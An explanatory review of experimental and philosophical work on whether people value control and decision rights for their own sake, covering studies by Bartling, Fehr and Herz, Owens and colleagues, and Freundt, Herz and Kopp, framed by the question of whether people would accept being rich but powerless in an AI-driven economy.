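# Do People Value Control Beyond What It Pays? The Experimental Evidence, and Whether People Would Accept Being Rich but Powerless Under AI

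## What does it mean to value control beyond what it pays?

Suppose two people do the same work, earn the same income and buy the same goods, but one chose the job and the goods while an official chose them for the other. Economists and psychologists who study the value of control ask whether people care about that difference, and how much money they would give up to make the choices themselves. The example adapts one from *Development as Freedom* by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2000), who imagined a dictator making every decision about production and allocation and arriving at exactly the result a market would have reached. Sen held that a person could still have very good reason to prefer the market. He distinguished the "culmination outcome", which is what people end up with, from the "comprehensive outcome", which also includes how they came by it.

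Artificial intelligence makes this a practical question. If machines come to do most of the work, they could make nearly everyone materially well off, but the decisions that shape society might pass to a few people or to the machines. Would people accept being rich but powerless, with little or no say in those decisions?

### Two reasons to want control

Control has instrumental value when it lets a person get a better outcome. For example, a patient may want to pick her own surgeon only because she expects to find a better one. Control has intrinsic value when a person values having it even if the outcome would be equally good without it.

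Standard economics has room for the first kind only. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, illustrates this with the budget set, all the bundles of goods a consumer can afford. If she loses every bundle except the one she was going to buy anyway, she is exactly as well off as before under the standard theory, although she no longer has a choice. Defenders of freedom have disagreed about whether the theory is wrong about this. As Sen reads them, Milton Friedman defended free choice mainly because it is productive, while James Buchanan, another free-market economist, thought there was no general defence of democratic procedures based on their results and argued for them on other grounds.

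The distinction has an exact form, which Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, set out for a person who can either pick from a set of options or leave the pick to a delegate. Let V(x) be what option x is worth to her if only consequences count, and let π(x) be the probability, as she sees it, that the delegate picks x. Leaving aside any charge for choosing, the instrumental value of control is then

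max V(x) − Σ π(x)·V(x),

that is, her best option minus the average of what she expects the delegate to deliver. Whatever she gains from choosing over and above this is intrinsic value, written d. In the simplest version of the model the two parts add up to the total value of control. The term d can be negative, for someone who finds choosing a burden. It is also only a comparison between choosing and delegating, so a positive d may come from enjoying the choice or from disliking that somebody else makes it.

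The two parts are hard to separate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose she values one holiday at £100 and another at £60, and expects the delegate to pick the better one three times in four. Delegating is worth £90 to her on average, so control has an instrumental value of £10. If she would pay up to £15 to choose for herself, the other £5 is intrinsic. But an observer sees only the £15. She would also pay up to £15 if she placed no intrinsic value on control but expected the delegate to pick the better holiday only five times in eight, because delegating would then be worth £85.

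Everyday behaviour rarely shows whether people value control for its own sake or for what it brings them. People who insist on running their own firm or managing their own savings usually also think they will do it better, or at least that they know their own tastes better than anyone else does. Economists have sometimes explained pay differences in self-employment and science by a taste for independence, but they inferred that taste from what remained after they had accounted for the causes they could measure. Freundt and colleagues object that a badly measured or missing cause could equally explain the remainder. They see a problem with surveys too, because a respondent who says that freedom of choice matters greatly to her may be thinking of the good things she would choose. Since tastes and beliefs vary so much, researchers have to remove the instrumental value of control separately for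 each person rather than correct for the average.

Even Sen's most striking historical case has the same problem. After the abolition of slavery in the United States, many planters tried to rebuild their work gangs with paid labour. According to the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, whom Sen quotes, the planters offered freedmen more than double the incomes they had received as slaves, and the attempts generally failed. The failures do suggest, as Sen argues, that freedom in employment and in working practice mattered a great deal to people. But gang labour was also gruelling, and it was the work freedmen had done as slaves. Those who turned it down were refusing the work itself as well as the loss of control, and the wage figures don't show how much each mattered.

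### Putting a price on control

Researchers usually express the strength of a preference as willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get or keep something. Freundt and colleagues measured it by having participants make ten decisions between "I choose" and "I delegate". Choosing had a price in points, which were convertible into money, and the price changed from one decision to the next. Someone who keeps the choice at a price of 50 points but gives it up at 70 has a willingness to pay between 50 and 70 points. Some prices were negative, meaning participants received a bonus for choosing. A participant who gives up that bonus to let a stranger decide has a negative willingness to pay for the choice.

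Such a figure measures the total value of control, including its instrumental value. It isolates the intrinsic value only if the experimenter has ensured that choosing leads to no better outcome than not choosing.

Researchers can't sell free elections in a laboratory, so they study goods like these with conjoint experiments, which are surveys made up of many small comparisons. A respondent might see two invented societies side by side and say which she would rather live in. Each society has a few features, such as its typical income, its crime rate and whether its government holds free elections, and a computer sets every feature at random. Free elections therefore appear as often with high incomes as with low ones, so if respondents choose the societies with elections more often, income cannot be the reason.

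Researchers can also use the same data to measure the value of elections in terms of income. Suppose, again with invented figures, that free elections raised the share of respondents who picked a society by 20 percentage points, and that each doubling of income raised it by 10. Elections would then be worth two doublings, or four times the income. That figure would still mix the two kinds of value. A respondent may want elections because she expects elected governments to run things better, and the experiment holds constant only the advantages it lists as separate features.

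Conjoint answers are stated choices, meaning that nothing happens to the respondent as a result. Incentivised choices have real consequences. Typically the experimenter draws one of a participant's decisions at random at the end and carries it out, so participants do best to treat each decision as the one that counts. Stated choices can deal with whole societies and whole lives, but respondents can profess a love of freedom without giving anything up for it. Incentivised choices avoid that weakness, but their stakes tend to be tiny. Freundt and colleagues, for example, had participants choose between lotteries with prizes of less than £3.

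The two sorts of evidence may not match. In the same experiment, the price participants put on choosing was unrelated to their scores on several standard psychological questionnaires about autonomy and control. Freundt and colleagues' explanation is that the questionnaires measure how free and capable people think they are, rather than how much they want to choose. That is plausible for most of the scales, but less so for the one on "desirability of control", which measures more or less directly how much people like to be in charge.

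### Control over what?

"Control" covers at least three things that people might want separately.

Personal control means deciding matters that affect one's own life and payoffs, as when a patient picks her own treatment. Political control means having a share in decisions that bind everyone, such as a vote in a referendum. The patient's choice may fully determine her treatment, but one ballot among millions almost never changes the result, so a voter who cares only about outcomes has little reason to pay for a vote.

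Power over others means deciding what other people get. A manager who divides a bonus pool between two employees has it, even if her own salary stays the same whatever she does. Similarly, participants in *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) divided earnings between two strangers while their own payment stayed fixed, so the experiment excluded any wish to control their own income from the measurement.

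Most laboratory work concerns personal control, probably because an experimenter can easily let a participant choose her own lottery but cannot give her a share in governing a country. Some experiments combine different kinds of control. In the delegation experiment of Bartling, Fehr and Herz, for example, the person with the decision right (the recognised authority to make a choice that affects payoffs) determined another participant's earnings as well as her own. This focus on personal control matters for the question about AI because a person who is rich but powerless may well still choose her own food, friends and holidays. She has mainly lost political control, which laboratory experiments have studied least.

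### Where the idea comes from

John Stuart Mill made the philosophical argument long before the experiments. In *On Liberty* (1859), he granted that someone who lets the world plan his life might be "guided in some good path" and come to no harm, but thought such a person had still lost something. One reason he gave was that judgement, foresight and self-control grow only through making choices. This argument is instrumental in a broad sense, because it treats choosing as a means to a better character. Elsewhere Mill came much closer to giving choice intrinsic value, writing that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". But a few lines later he compared lives to boots that have to fit the wearer, which suggests that choice matters for an outcome, a good fit.

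Mill thought that even despotism does not have its worst effects as long as individuality survives under it, which puts personal control ahead of political control. He also complained that the main obstacle to his doctrine was most people's indifference to individuality. Experimental subjects giving their choices away would be consistent with that complaint.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the concern with freedom into the capability approach, a way of judging how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be, instead of by their income or happiness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a woman has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there. Someone who lives next door to the station has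 the capability even if they stay at home on election day. The approach is a theory about what matters in a life and does not predict what anyone would pay for it.

In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) present self-determination theory, which posits three innate psychological needs: competence, relatedness (connection with other people) and autonomy. By a need they mean something a person must have to grow and stay well. Autonomy in their sense is not quite the same as holding a decision right. A person is autonomous when she stands behind what she is doing, even if she is following somebody else's plan. Deci and Ryan don't count power as a need because, they argue, many people have flourished without it.

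In *Power*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) distinguished people who want power as a means from people who want it as an end. A politician of the first kind enters public life to get certain measures passed, while one of the second kind adopts whatever programme is likely to bring personal success. Russell also claimed that once people have a moderate degree of comfort, they will pursue power rather than wealth. If that were true of most people, a world of rich but powerless citizens would be very unstable. But he supported the claim with anecdotes about figures such as Xerxes and Newton, and he qualified it by writing that love of power is very unevenly spread and that people who know they are not competent at something prefer to follow a leader. He also noticed that some kinds of control can be shared more widely than others, since everyone can have some self-direction but not everyone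 can be a dictator.

### Accepting, benefiting, and justice

Most of these writers asked what is good for people or what people are owed. Whether people would accept being rich but powerless is a question about behaviour, namely whether they would agree to the arrangement beforehand and whether they would tolerate or resist it once it was in place. Experiments on the value of control bear directly on how people would behave, but they bear on what is good for people or owed to them only with further premises.

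People can accept an arrangement that is bad for them. Deci and Ryan hold that a lack of autonomy harms people whether or not they consciously value autonomy. They add that a hungry person usually tries harder and harder to find food, while people whose psychological needs go unmet more readily adjust, and may stop trying to satisfy those needs directly. If they are right, a population could accept powerlessness without protest and still be harmed by it.

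Contentment would not make the arrangement just, either. Sen describes a disabled man who has come to terms with his condition and takes pleasure in small mercies. He can be cheerful and still be unable to move about freely, and he keeps whatever claim he has on others for help. Conversely, people may angrily refuse an arrangement that would have done them good and wronged nobody.

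## How do experiments separate liking control from liking what it buys?

To test whether people value control for its own sake, economists look for people who keep control when it costs them money, then try to rule out other reasons for keeping it. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) found that participants kept decisions they would have done better to hand over. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet on either themselves or a partner, and they bet on themselves more often than their own estimates of the odds justified. But regret, overconfidence or a dislike of unknown odds could also explain such choices, so Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed a more elaborate experiment to isolate the intrinsic value of control.

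### Principals who would not delegate

In the game that Fehr and colleagues ran in Zurich, a "principal" starts with the decision right and an "agent" can only advise. Each pair must pick one of 36 cards. One card lies face up and pays both players 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is best for the principal and pays her 40 points, another is best for the agent and pays him 40, and the other 33 pay nothing. Either player can search for the good cards, at a cost that rises with the square of their effort. A player who chooses an effort of 60, for example, has a 60% chance of seeing what every card is worth. The player without the decision right then recommends a card, and the player with it chooses one.

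Before the search begins, the principal may transfer the decision right to the agent for that round. The agent will then search harder, because she can no longer overrule him, and she can spend less on her own search. Whether delegating raises her income depends on how much his favourite card pays her. In two of the four versions of the game it paid her 35 points, nearly as much as her own favourite, and a principal who cared only about her expected income should always have delegated. Principals delegated in only 35.5% of rounds in one of these versions and 42.7% in the other. They did respond to incentives, delegating in about 15% of rounds where the agent's card paid them only 20 points and keeping control was the better policy. In the versions that favoured delegation, principals who delegated earned on average 30.4% more in one and 44.5% more in the other than those who kept control.

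Low expectations of agents' effort don't seem to explain most decisions to keep control. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how much effort they expected, and used the answers to work out what each one who kept control could have earned by delegating. By these estimates, principals would have gained from delegating in 68% of cases in one version and 92% in the other. The experimenters didn't pay for accurate estimates, so some principals may have answered carelessly. Practice helped only a little. In 50-round sessions with a larger gain from delegating, principals delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

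Fehr and colleagues suspected that principals keep control to avoid regret. A principal who delegates can still search, and she may discover which card is best for her just before the agent picks a different one. She then knows she would have had the better card if she had kept the decision right. In an appendix, they call this "overrule regret". A principal who wants to avoid it has a reason to keep control even if she takes no pleasure in choosing.

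They found several signs of regret. Principals who had just been overruled by an agent were less likely to delegate in the next round, even accounting for the payoff they had received. In another version of the game, principals could not search after delegating, so they could never find out what they had missed. They delegated 67.1% of the time, against 41.3% in a comparison group where the agent could overrule them, although the comparison group had more to gain from delegating. The two groups had only 30 principals in total. Principals who had turned down more small win-or-lose gambles also delegated less. This fits regret, but people also turn down gambles because they dislike risk or losses.

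Regret and a taste for control may not be competing explanations here. After one set of sessions, Fehr and colleagues asked principals to rate two situations that paid them the same. In both, they had delegated and the agent had picked his own favourite. On average, principals rated the situation 5.97 out of 7 when they had learned nothing about the cards, and 4.59 when they had known their best card and the agent had ignored it. They may have minded missing out on points, or they may have minded that the agent disregarded their view. The second motive is close to what people ordinarily mean by wanting control, and the authority game can't separate it from the first. Regret over missed cards also can't explain why principals kept control in a third of rounds when they had no way of discovering what they had missed.

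### Betting on oneself

In an experiment reported in a 2012 working paper, Owens and colleagues removed the conflict of interest. They gave 108 participants, mostly University of Delaware students, a quiz of logic puzzles. Most participants first previewed each question for 15 seconds and estimated their chance of answering it correctly. They also previewed the questions on a partner's quiz and estimated the partner's chances. They learned only afterwards that they would choose between pairs of bets. One bet paid $20 if the participant answered a certain question of her own correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered one of his correctly. The screen showed her the two probabilities she had stated earlier, so someone interested only in money just had to pick the bet with the higher one.

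Participants' estimates were used to separate overconfidence from a desire for control. Someone who overrates her own ability will bet on herself too often because she expects to win, not because she wants control. With accurate beliefs, participants who wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time. Given their stated beliefs, they would have done so 56.4% of the time, so overconfidence accounts for 6.4 percentage points. Participants actually bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, and the published paper calls the remaining 8.5 points an aggregate control premium. The gap was smaller in the 2012 version, at 3.6 points (59.9% against 56.3%).

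In both versions, Owens and colleagues estimated that participants gave up an average of 8 to 15% of what they could expect to earn from the bet. The range comes from two ways of interpreting the same choices. Suppose a participant bets on herself when the odds are equal but switches to her partner when his chance is 20 percentage points better. Her true cut-off lies somewhere in between. Placing it at the midpoint, 10 points, gives an average sacrifice of $1.19. Assuming that everyone who never knowingly took the worse bet would give up nothing for control gives $0.62. Participants were also sensitive to the price, knowingly taking the worse bet mostly when the two chances were within 10 points of each other and hardly ever when the gap exceeded 20.

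Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds, is harder to rule out. A participant knows roughly how good she is at puzzles but knows nothing about her partner, and she might avoid betting on him only for that reason. Owens and colleagues therefore gave some participants the partner's own estimate of his chances, and gave others that estimate plus his score on a practice quiz and the question's past success rate. The average individual premium did not shrink as the information improved, and if anything it grew. But when they pooled all the choices, the gap between actual and money-maximising behaviour fell from 4.4 points to 0.4 in the best-informed group. They attributed this to a few people who repeatedly bet on their partners even though it lowered their expected earnings. With only about 30 people in each group, the results don't settle whether ambiguity aversion explains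 the premium.

A participant took the quiz whichever way she bet, so she chose only whose answer her money would depend on. Betting on herself gave her no decision right. Pride or the fun of backing herself could explain her bet just as well as a wish to be in charge.

### Pricing the same gamble twice

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) again pairs a principal with an agent but changes what the principal decides. Participants first reveal the point at which they are indifferent between delegating and keeping control. The same participants then put a price on the money at stake under each of those two options, this time with nobody delegating anything.

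In the first part, a project either succeeds or fails. Whoever holds the decision right chooses between two alternatives, one of which usually pays the principal more and the other the agent more. The holder also chooses an effort level, a number up to 100 that is the percentage chance of success, and only the holder pays for that effort. If the project fails, both players get a fixed lower payment, minus any effort cost for the holder.

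The principal and the agent each write down the alternative and the effort they would choose if they held the decision right. The principal then states a minimum requirement, the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give him the right. She does not know what effort he has chosen and can no longer influence it. If his effort meets her requirement, he gets the right and his choices take effect. Otherwise, she keeps the right and her choices take effect.

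The principal's best strategy is to state her true point of indifference. Suppose she would rather delegate if the agent's effort is at least 55, and otherwise decide herself. If she asks for 70, she may keep control when she would rather delegate, and if she asks for 40, she may delegate when she would rather decide herself. Her best answer does not depend on what effort she expects from the agent. Even if she is sure that the agent has chosen an effort of 10, she has no reason to state anything other than 55. Bartling, Fehr and Herz therefore did not need to know what principals believed about agents, whereas researchers using the authority game did.

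At the point of indifference the principal is weighing two gambles with known odds. The control gamble is what she faces if she keeps the right, given her own alternative and effort. The delegation gamble is what she faces if the agent picks the alternative he prefers and his effort only just meets her requirement. If she is indifferent between the two situations and also places some value on holding the right itself, then, as Bartling and colleagues wrote in their 2013 version,

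value of control gamble + intrinsic value of the decision right = value of delegation gamble.

So if she cares about control, she will delegate only when the gamble she gets by delegating is worth more money than the one she gets by deciding herself.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. A successful project pays the principal 200 points under her own alternative and 150 under the agent's, and failure pays 100. She would choose an effort of 50, which costs her 25 points. If she sets a minimum requirement of 70, the two gambles look like this:

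| | Chance of success | Her payoff if it succeeds | Her payoff if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control gamble | 50% | 175 | 75 | 125 |
| Delegation gamble | 70% | 150 | 100 | 135 |

If she judges gambles by their average payoff, the decision right is worth 10 points to her, or 8% of the control gamble. If she had cared only about money, she would have set the requirement at 50, where the delegation gamble would also have averaged 125 points.

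The experiment has a second part because people do not all judge gambles by their averages. Participants see the gambles from the first part again, in random order and with no mention of principals, agents or delegation. For each one they state their certainty equivalent, the sure sum they find as good as the gamble. The computer then draws a sum at random. If it is at least as large as the stated figure, the participant receives the drawn sum, and if it is smaller, she plays the gamble. She does best to state her true figure, because overstating it could leave her with a gamble she likes less than the drawn sum, and understating it could leave her with a sum she likes less than the gamble. A principal who dislikes risk might state 115 for the control gamble in the table and 130 for the delegation gamble. The intrinsic value she places on control would then be 15 points, or 13% of 115.

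Each gamble also paid a second participant, as the project had paid the agent, so the prices already include any concern a principal has for other people's earnings.

The design also removes much of what made the earlier experiments hard to interpret. Success depends on a stated percentage and not on skill, so overconfidence can have little effect on choices. The principal knows the odds in both gambles, has no cards to discover, and makes no recommendation that the agent could ignore. She could still regret delegating if the project then failed.

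### What they found, and whether it held up

Principals priced the delegation gambles 16.7% higher than the control gambles on average, and the large majority placed a positive value on the decision right. Bartling and colleagues used ten versions of the game, combining five sets of payoffs with two levels of stakes, and the result held in all of them. Principals who put a high value on the right in one version tended to do so in others, which is consistent with a fairly stable preference.

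Principals placed less intrinsic value on control when their interests conflicted more with the agent's. People have more to fear from an agent who wants something different, but that fear gives control an instrumental value, which the method excludes.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, which has the same title as the original paper, repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals. They found an average premium of 17.0%, significantly above zero in each of the ten games. When Buffat and colleagues published the study in 2023, they described the match with the original result as one of "remarkable accuracy". The match makes a fluke very unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the experiment measures what it is supposed to, because the Cologne team used the original instructions and software, and any misunderstanding these caused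 would have affected the replication too.

### Other ways to get the same gap

In the Cologne sessions, the player who held the decision right could also roll the dice that decided whether the project succeeded, and some people feel luckier when they throw the dice themselves. The principal also starts with the right, so delegating may feel like a loss, and people often mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Buffat and colleagues measured both the illusion of control and loss aversion. As in the original study, neither was correlated with the value a participant placed on the decision right. That counts against both explanations, though a short task may measure such traits only roughly. Nobody asked the agents what they would pay to acquire the right, so the results show only what principals would give up to keep it.

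Reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness or unkindness, could affect choices in the first part but not the second. A principal might refuse to delegate in order to punish an agent who would choose selfishly, and her refusal would look like valuing control for its own sake. The payoffs make this unlikely. If both players choose the effort that maximises their own income, the agent earns at least as much in all ten games when the principal keeps control, because she then bears the cost of the effort, so keeping control would not punish him financially. The wish to punish should also be strongest in the games where the agent's preferred alternative costs the principal most, but Bartling and colleagues found lower values of control in those games. In two of the games both alternatives pay the same, so the agent has no selfish alternative to pick, and the Cologne principals still showed premiums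 of 14% and 24%.

Preference reversals are a more serious problem. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected, often because a large prize raises the price they set. Bartling and colleagues infer indifference from choices in the first part and measure value from prices in the second, so a reversal could create a gap between the prices of the two gambles even if people place no intrinsic value on control. It could even explain the link between that gap and conflict of interest. When interests are closely aligned, the delegation gamble tends to have the larger top prize, because the agent's alternative pays the principal almost as much as her own and the principal bears no effort cost.

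But the attraction of a large top prize doesn't explain the whole premium. In the four games with the sharpest conflict, the control gamble has the larger top prize if the principal chooses her income-maximising effort, so attraction to the prize should lower the measured premium. The Cologne principals still averaged a premium of about 16% in those games. The evidence that people value control for its own sake therefore looks stronger than the evidence that this value is related to conflict.

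Confusion is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the task is complicated. Participants in Cologne had to answer every test question correctly before they could start, and careless answers alone would tend to produce negative premiums as well as positive ones. But a shared misunderstanding could bias the premiums in one direction. For example, a principal who treats the minimum requirement as an opening bid in a negotiation will ask for too much effort in every game, whether or not she cares about control. Participants had clear instructions that the agent had already chosen, but some may not have absorbed this.

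Careless answers can also inflate the percentage, because it divides the gap by the price of the control gamble. Suppose, with invented figures, that both gambles are worth 125 points to everyone, but half of the participants price the control gamble at 100 by mistake and half at 150. The first half show a premium of 25% and the second half a premium of minus 17%. The average is about plus 4%, even though nobody values control. Errors of that size would not account for 16.7%, and Bartling and colleagues also found a significant difference in the prices themselves, which this problem does not affect. The sign of the premium is more reliable than its exact size. Freundt and colleagues warn that standard ways of finding a person's point of indifference are reliable only if people choose consistently. They use a simpler method, in which they first find two options a person likes equally and then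 ask what she would pay to pick between them. It also yields a positive average.

Buffat and colleagues also have evidence that bears on confusion, though they collected it for another purpose. They had 30 pairs of people play the principal jointly, discussing each decision in a chat window. The pairs showed an average premium of 17.6%, about the same as individuals. But the premium averaged only 8.6% in the 21 pairs where neither member reported feeling shut out or giving up, and 38.7% in the other nine. People who talk a problem through calmly may correct some of their mistakes, which would mean that part of the individual premium consists of such mistakes. Or discussion may turn people's attention to the money. Nine pairs are very few, and the researchers sorted the pairs by how members said they felt afterwards, so people who were bad at the task may have been more likely to end up in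 the unhappy group.

Even a correctly measured intrinsic value may combine several motives, which experimenters have since tried to separate.

### How far the stakes went

If people would pay only a fixed premium, say 50 cents, for the satisfaction of being in charge, it would not matter in important decisions. Bartling and colleagues could test this because five of their games repeated the other five with all payoffs doubled. The intrinsic value of control rose at least in proportion to the stakes. In the replication, the premium was 14.1% of the control gamble in the low-stakes games and 19.9% in the high-stakes games. That difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.07), but a fixed premium would have halved the percentage.

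The doubling started from small stakes. In Cologne, where 100 points were worth €2, a project paid between €2 and €11.20 before effort costs. A 17% premium would have been between 40 cents and €1.20 for a principal who chose the income-maximising effort and judged gambles by their average payoffs. The bets in the quiz experiment were for $20.

Nobody knows whether the 16.7% premium holds for larger sums. On an income of €60,000, it would be about €10,000 a year, but the largest payoff in the Cologne games was less than a five-thousandth of that income. The percentage also applies only to money that depends on the decision in question, so it doesn't measure how much people value political control.

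## How common is the preference, and who would rather not choose?

Most principals in Bartling, Fehr and Herz's experiment valued control for its own sake, by 16.7% on average, but they were doing a complicated task in a laboratory. Freundt and colleagues devised a simpler task that people could do online. Slightly more than half of their 1,422 participants would pay to make a choice themselves, about a fifth would pay nothing either way, and more than a quarter would pay to have somebody else choose.

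### Choosing between two equally good gambles

The method has two steps. The first is to find two gambles that a participant likes equally. Gamble A always gives her a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. Gamble B gives her equal chances of 600 points and a larger prize, which varies between 1,890 and 2,840 points. She chooses between A and B ten times, while a computer adjusts the larger prize to make each choice as informative as possible. If she chooses consistently, the computer can find the prize that makes her indifferent to within 10 points, which are worth less than a penny. Someone who judges gambles by their averages is indifferent when the prize is 2,100 points, because both gambles then average 1,350. Someone who dislikes risk needs a larger prize.

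In the second step, she sees A next to the version of B that she likes equally. She then decides ten times, at different prices, whether to choose a gamble herself or delegate the choice. The delegate is another participant, who receives a fixed payment that doesn't depend on either gamble.

Suppose she is indifferent when the prize in B is 2,300 points, and finds each gamble exactly as good as a sure 1,300 points. If she picks for herself, she gets something worth 1,300. If the stranger picks A, she gets something worth 1,300, and the same is true if the stranger picks B. Whatever she believes about the stranger, the instrumental value of control is

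max V(x) − Σ π(x)·V(x) = 1,300 − 1,300 = 0.

If she still pays 50 points to make the pick, choosing rather than delegating has an intrinsic value to her of at least 50 points. If she gives up a 50-point bonus to let the stranger pick, that value is minus 50 or lower. Ambiguity aversion, which complicated the quiz experiment of Owens and colleagues, can't explain either decision, because how likely the stranger is to pick A makes no difference.

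### How many people would pay

Freundt and colleagues ran the experiment online in 2021 and 2022. Participants in the first round were mainly Europeans, and the second round included many Americans. They then repeated the experiment with students in a laboratory in Fribourg and later ran an online version in which a coin toss replaced the stranger.

| Group | People | Would pay to choose | Would pay nothing | Would pay not to choose | Average, in points | Average, as share of gamble A |
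|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, stranger picks | 1,422 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 67 | 5.0% |
| The most consistent of these | 696 | 54.7% | 23.4% | 21.8% | 76 | 5.6% |
| Fribourg students, stranger picks | 123 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 43 | 3.2% |
| Online, coin picks | 195 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 33 | 2.4% |

The 5.0% average combines two groups with opposite preferences. Online participants who wanted to choose would pay 184 points on average, or 14% of gamble A's value. Those who wanted to avoid choosing would pay 119 points, or 9%. The median participant would pay only 12 points to choose, about a penny.

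The average is also well below the 16.7% premium. Freundt and colleagues think this is because their method excludes other motives more thoroughly. That may be part of the reason, but the tasks also differ. The earlier principals gave up authority over a whole project that also affected someone else's pay, whereas participants here gave up a single pick between two equally good gambles.

Points were worth much more in Fribourg, at 5 Swiss francs per thousand, yet the students' average of 43 points did not differ significantly from the online average. So the value of choosing doesn't seem to be a fixed few pence, although the Fribourg sums were still small.

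### Did the method really find indifference?

If the first step goes wrong, a participant may slightly prefer one gamble and pay to get it, in which case she is paying for a better outcome. Freundt and colleagues excluded 370 people whose answers never revealed a point of indifference, and scored everyone else on how consistently they had chosen. For the 49% with the top score, they estimated that picking the better gamble could add less than 1% to the gambles' value, yet these people were willing to pay 5.6% on average. A poor match between the gambles could have inflated the payments substantially only among the 4% who chose least consistently.

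Of the 743 participants who ended up choosing, 49.3% took A and 50.7% took B. This split is consistent with indifference, but it would also appear if half strictly preferred A and half strictly preferred B. In that case, people whose version of B had come out too generous should have picked B more often, and Freundt and colleagues found no link between the size of the prize and the pick. The *Online Appendix* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) recalculates each person's willingness to pay under three other assumptions about how people value risky money, and the average moves by less than one point.

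The shares in the table are less reliable than the averages. Participants counted as willing to pay nothing only if they refused every price and accepted every bonus, including some as small as 10 points. A single mistake could put an indifferent person in another group, so the true share of people who don't care is probably higher than 19.1%. The figures for the most consistent participants and for the students support this.

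The 27.1% who pay to avoid this choice dislike choosing when they have nothing to gain from it, but they may still want to choose their own doctors to get better care. They also gave up the choice voluntarily, so they are poor evidence about how people react to having control taken from them.

Freundt and colleagues point out two further limits. If autonomy is like most goods, an extra choice is worth less to people who already have many, as the participants presumably did. People with very few choices might pay much more. Participants also stated their preference only after learning that they could choose or delegate, and someone who had never had the option might not miss it. For a population that has lost most of its say, the first limit suggests that the experiment underestimates the value of control, while the second suggests that it overestimates it.

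### When a coin decides

The average fell by half, from 67 points to 33, when a coin toss replaced the stranger. Participants who delegate give up the choice in both versions, so the difference suggests that people pay partly to avoid having another person decide for them. This motive is interference aversion, which some economists call "dependence aversion". Among the most consistent participants in the coin version, the average was only 15 points, which could easily be due to chance, but there were just 97 of them.

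Freundt and colleagues recruited the coin group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. They did so in August 2023, more than a year after recruiting the others, and excluded Americans. Some of the gap could therefore reflect differences in who took part. Participants also knew the odds with the coin but not with the stranger, although that should not matter to somebody who likes both gambles equally.

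The share of people who would hand over a choice probably also depends on who would make it for them. Freundt and Herz (2024), in *From Partisanship to Preference*, found that people are more reluctant to depend on a decision-maker whose identity contrasts with their own. Their design ruled out differences in what participants expected the decision-maker to do. The online experiment covers only one case, an anonymous stranger.

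### Who they are and where they live

Personal characteristics explain little of the variation. In the online experiment, men would pay more than women to choose, and people who described themselves as willing to take risks would pay more than cautious people. Trust in others made no difference, which fits the claim that people were not paying to insure against a bad pick. If they had been, distrustful people should have paid more.

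Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured the preference in large samples of the general population in nine countries. They found it widespread, but with stark differences between countries. Within countries, people who cared more about self-reliance and personal identity had a stronger preference. The national averages, however, did not follow the usual measures of individualism. They were correlated with power distance, a measure of how people in a country see hierarchy and how far they favour it, and they helped predict how much firms in a country delegate to their local managers. With only nine countries, one unusual case could create or hide such a pattern, and Freundt and Herz call the evidence suggestive.

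In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) found much more agreement across countries when they asked a different question. They surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Japan, Turkey and the United States, about two imaginary patients, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who need the same minor operation and differ only in which hospitals their insurance lets them choose. In one comparison, Mr Green can go only to a hospital rated 80% for staff and 75% for comfort. Mr Yellow can go there or to one rated 71% for staff and 89% for comfort. For each of 15 pairs of plans, respondents said who had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and whose plan was better overall.

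Suppose a respondent thinks the first hospital is the best. Both patients can have it, so the plans are equally good under standard economic theory. If she still says Mr Yellow has the better plan, Ferreira and colleagues count her as valuing freedom intrinsically. More than 80% of respondents did this at least once, and they did it in 48% of the cases where it was possible.

The 48% is the more informative figure. Each question about the overall plan had three possible answers, so someone answering at random would favour the freer plan a third of the time. Over just five relevant comparisons, that person would have an 87% chance of favouring it at least once. Ferreira and colleagues ran several checks and concluded that random answers did not drive their results, and 48% is well above a third. But respondents always judged the plans right after answering a question about freedom, which may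 have made freedom seem more important.

Respondents also gave up nothing for their answers, and they were judging what was good for someone else. Ferreira and colleagues therefore interpret the results mainly as preferences about policy. People may well believe that patients should be able to choose their hospital without much wanting to choose one themselves. This difference could also explain why the answers were so similar in ten countries while willingness to pay varied sharply across nine. Freedom here meant the number of options, whereas Freundt and colleagues kept the options the same and varied who chose.

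### A German study with a negative average

Grüner and Rohde (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Value of Choice*. They ran an experiment with 3,984 people in the German Internet Panel, a regular survey based on a random sample of the population. Participants chose one of three coin-toss gambles. The safest paid €9 or €11, the next €7 or €14 and the riskiest €5 or €17. The researchers paid 750 randomly drawn participants what their gamble yielded.

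Some participants chose from all three gambles at once. The others saw one gamble on its own and the other two as a pair. They could take the single gamble, or take the pair and then choose between its two gambles. Both groups could see all three gambles from the start, so anyone who cared only about the gambles should have picked the same one in either version.

When participants saw all three gambles together, 24% picked the one listed first, compared with 38% when that gamble stood alone. From these choices, Grüner and Rohde estimated that making a second decision had a negative value on average. Values across the population ranged from minus 11% to plus 8% of the gamble's payoff, and about 41% of people had a positive value.

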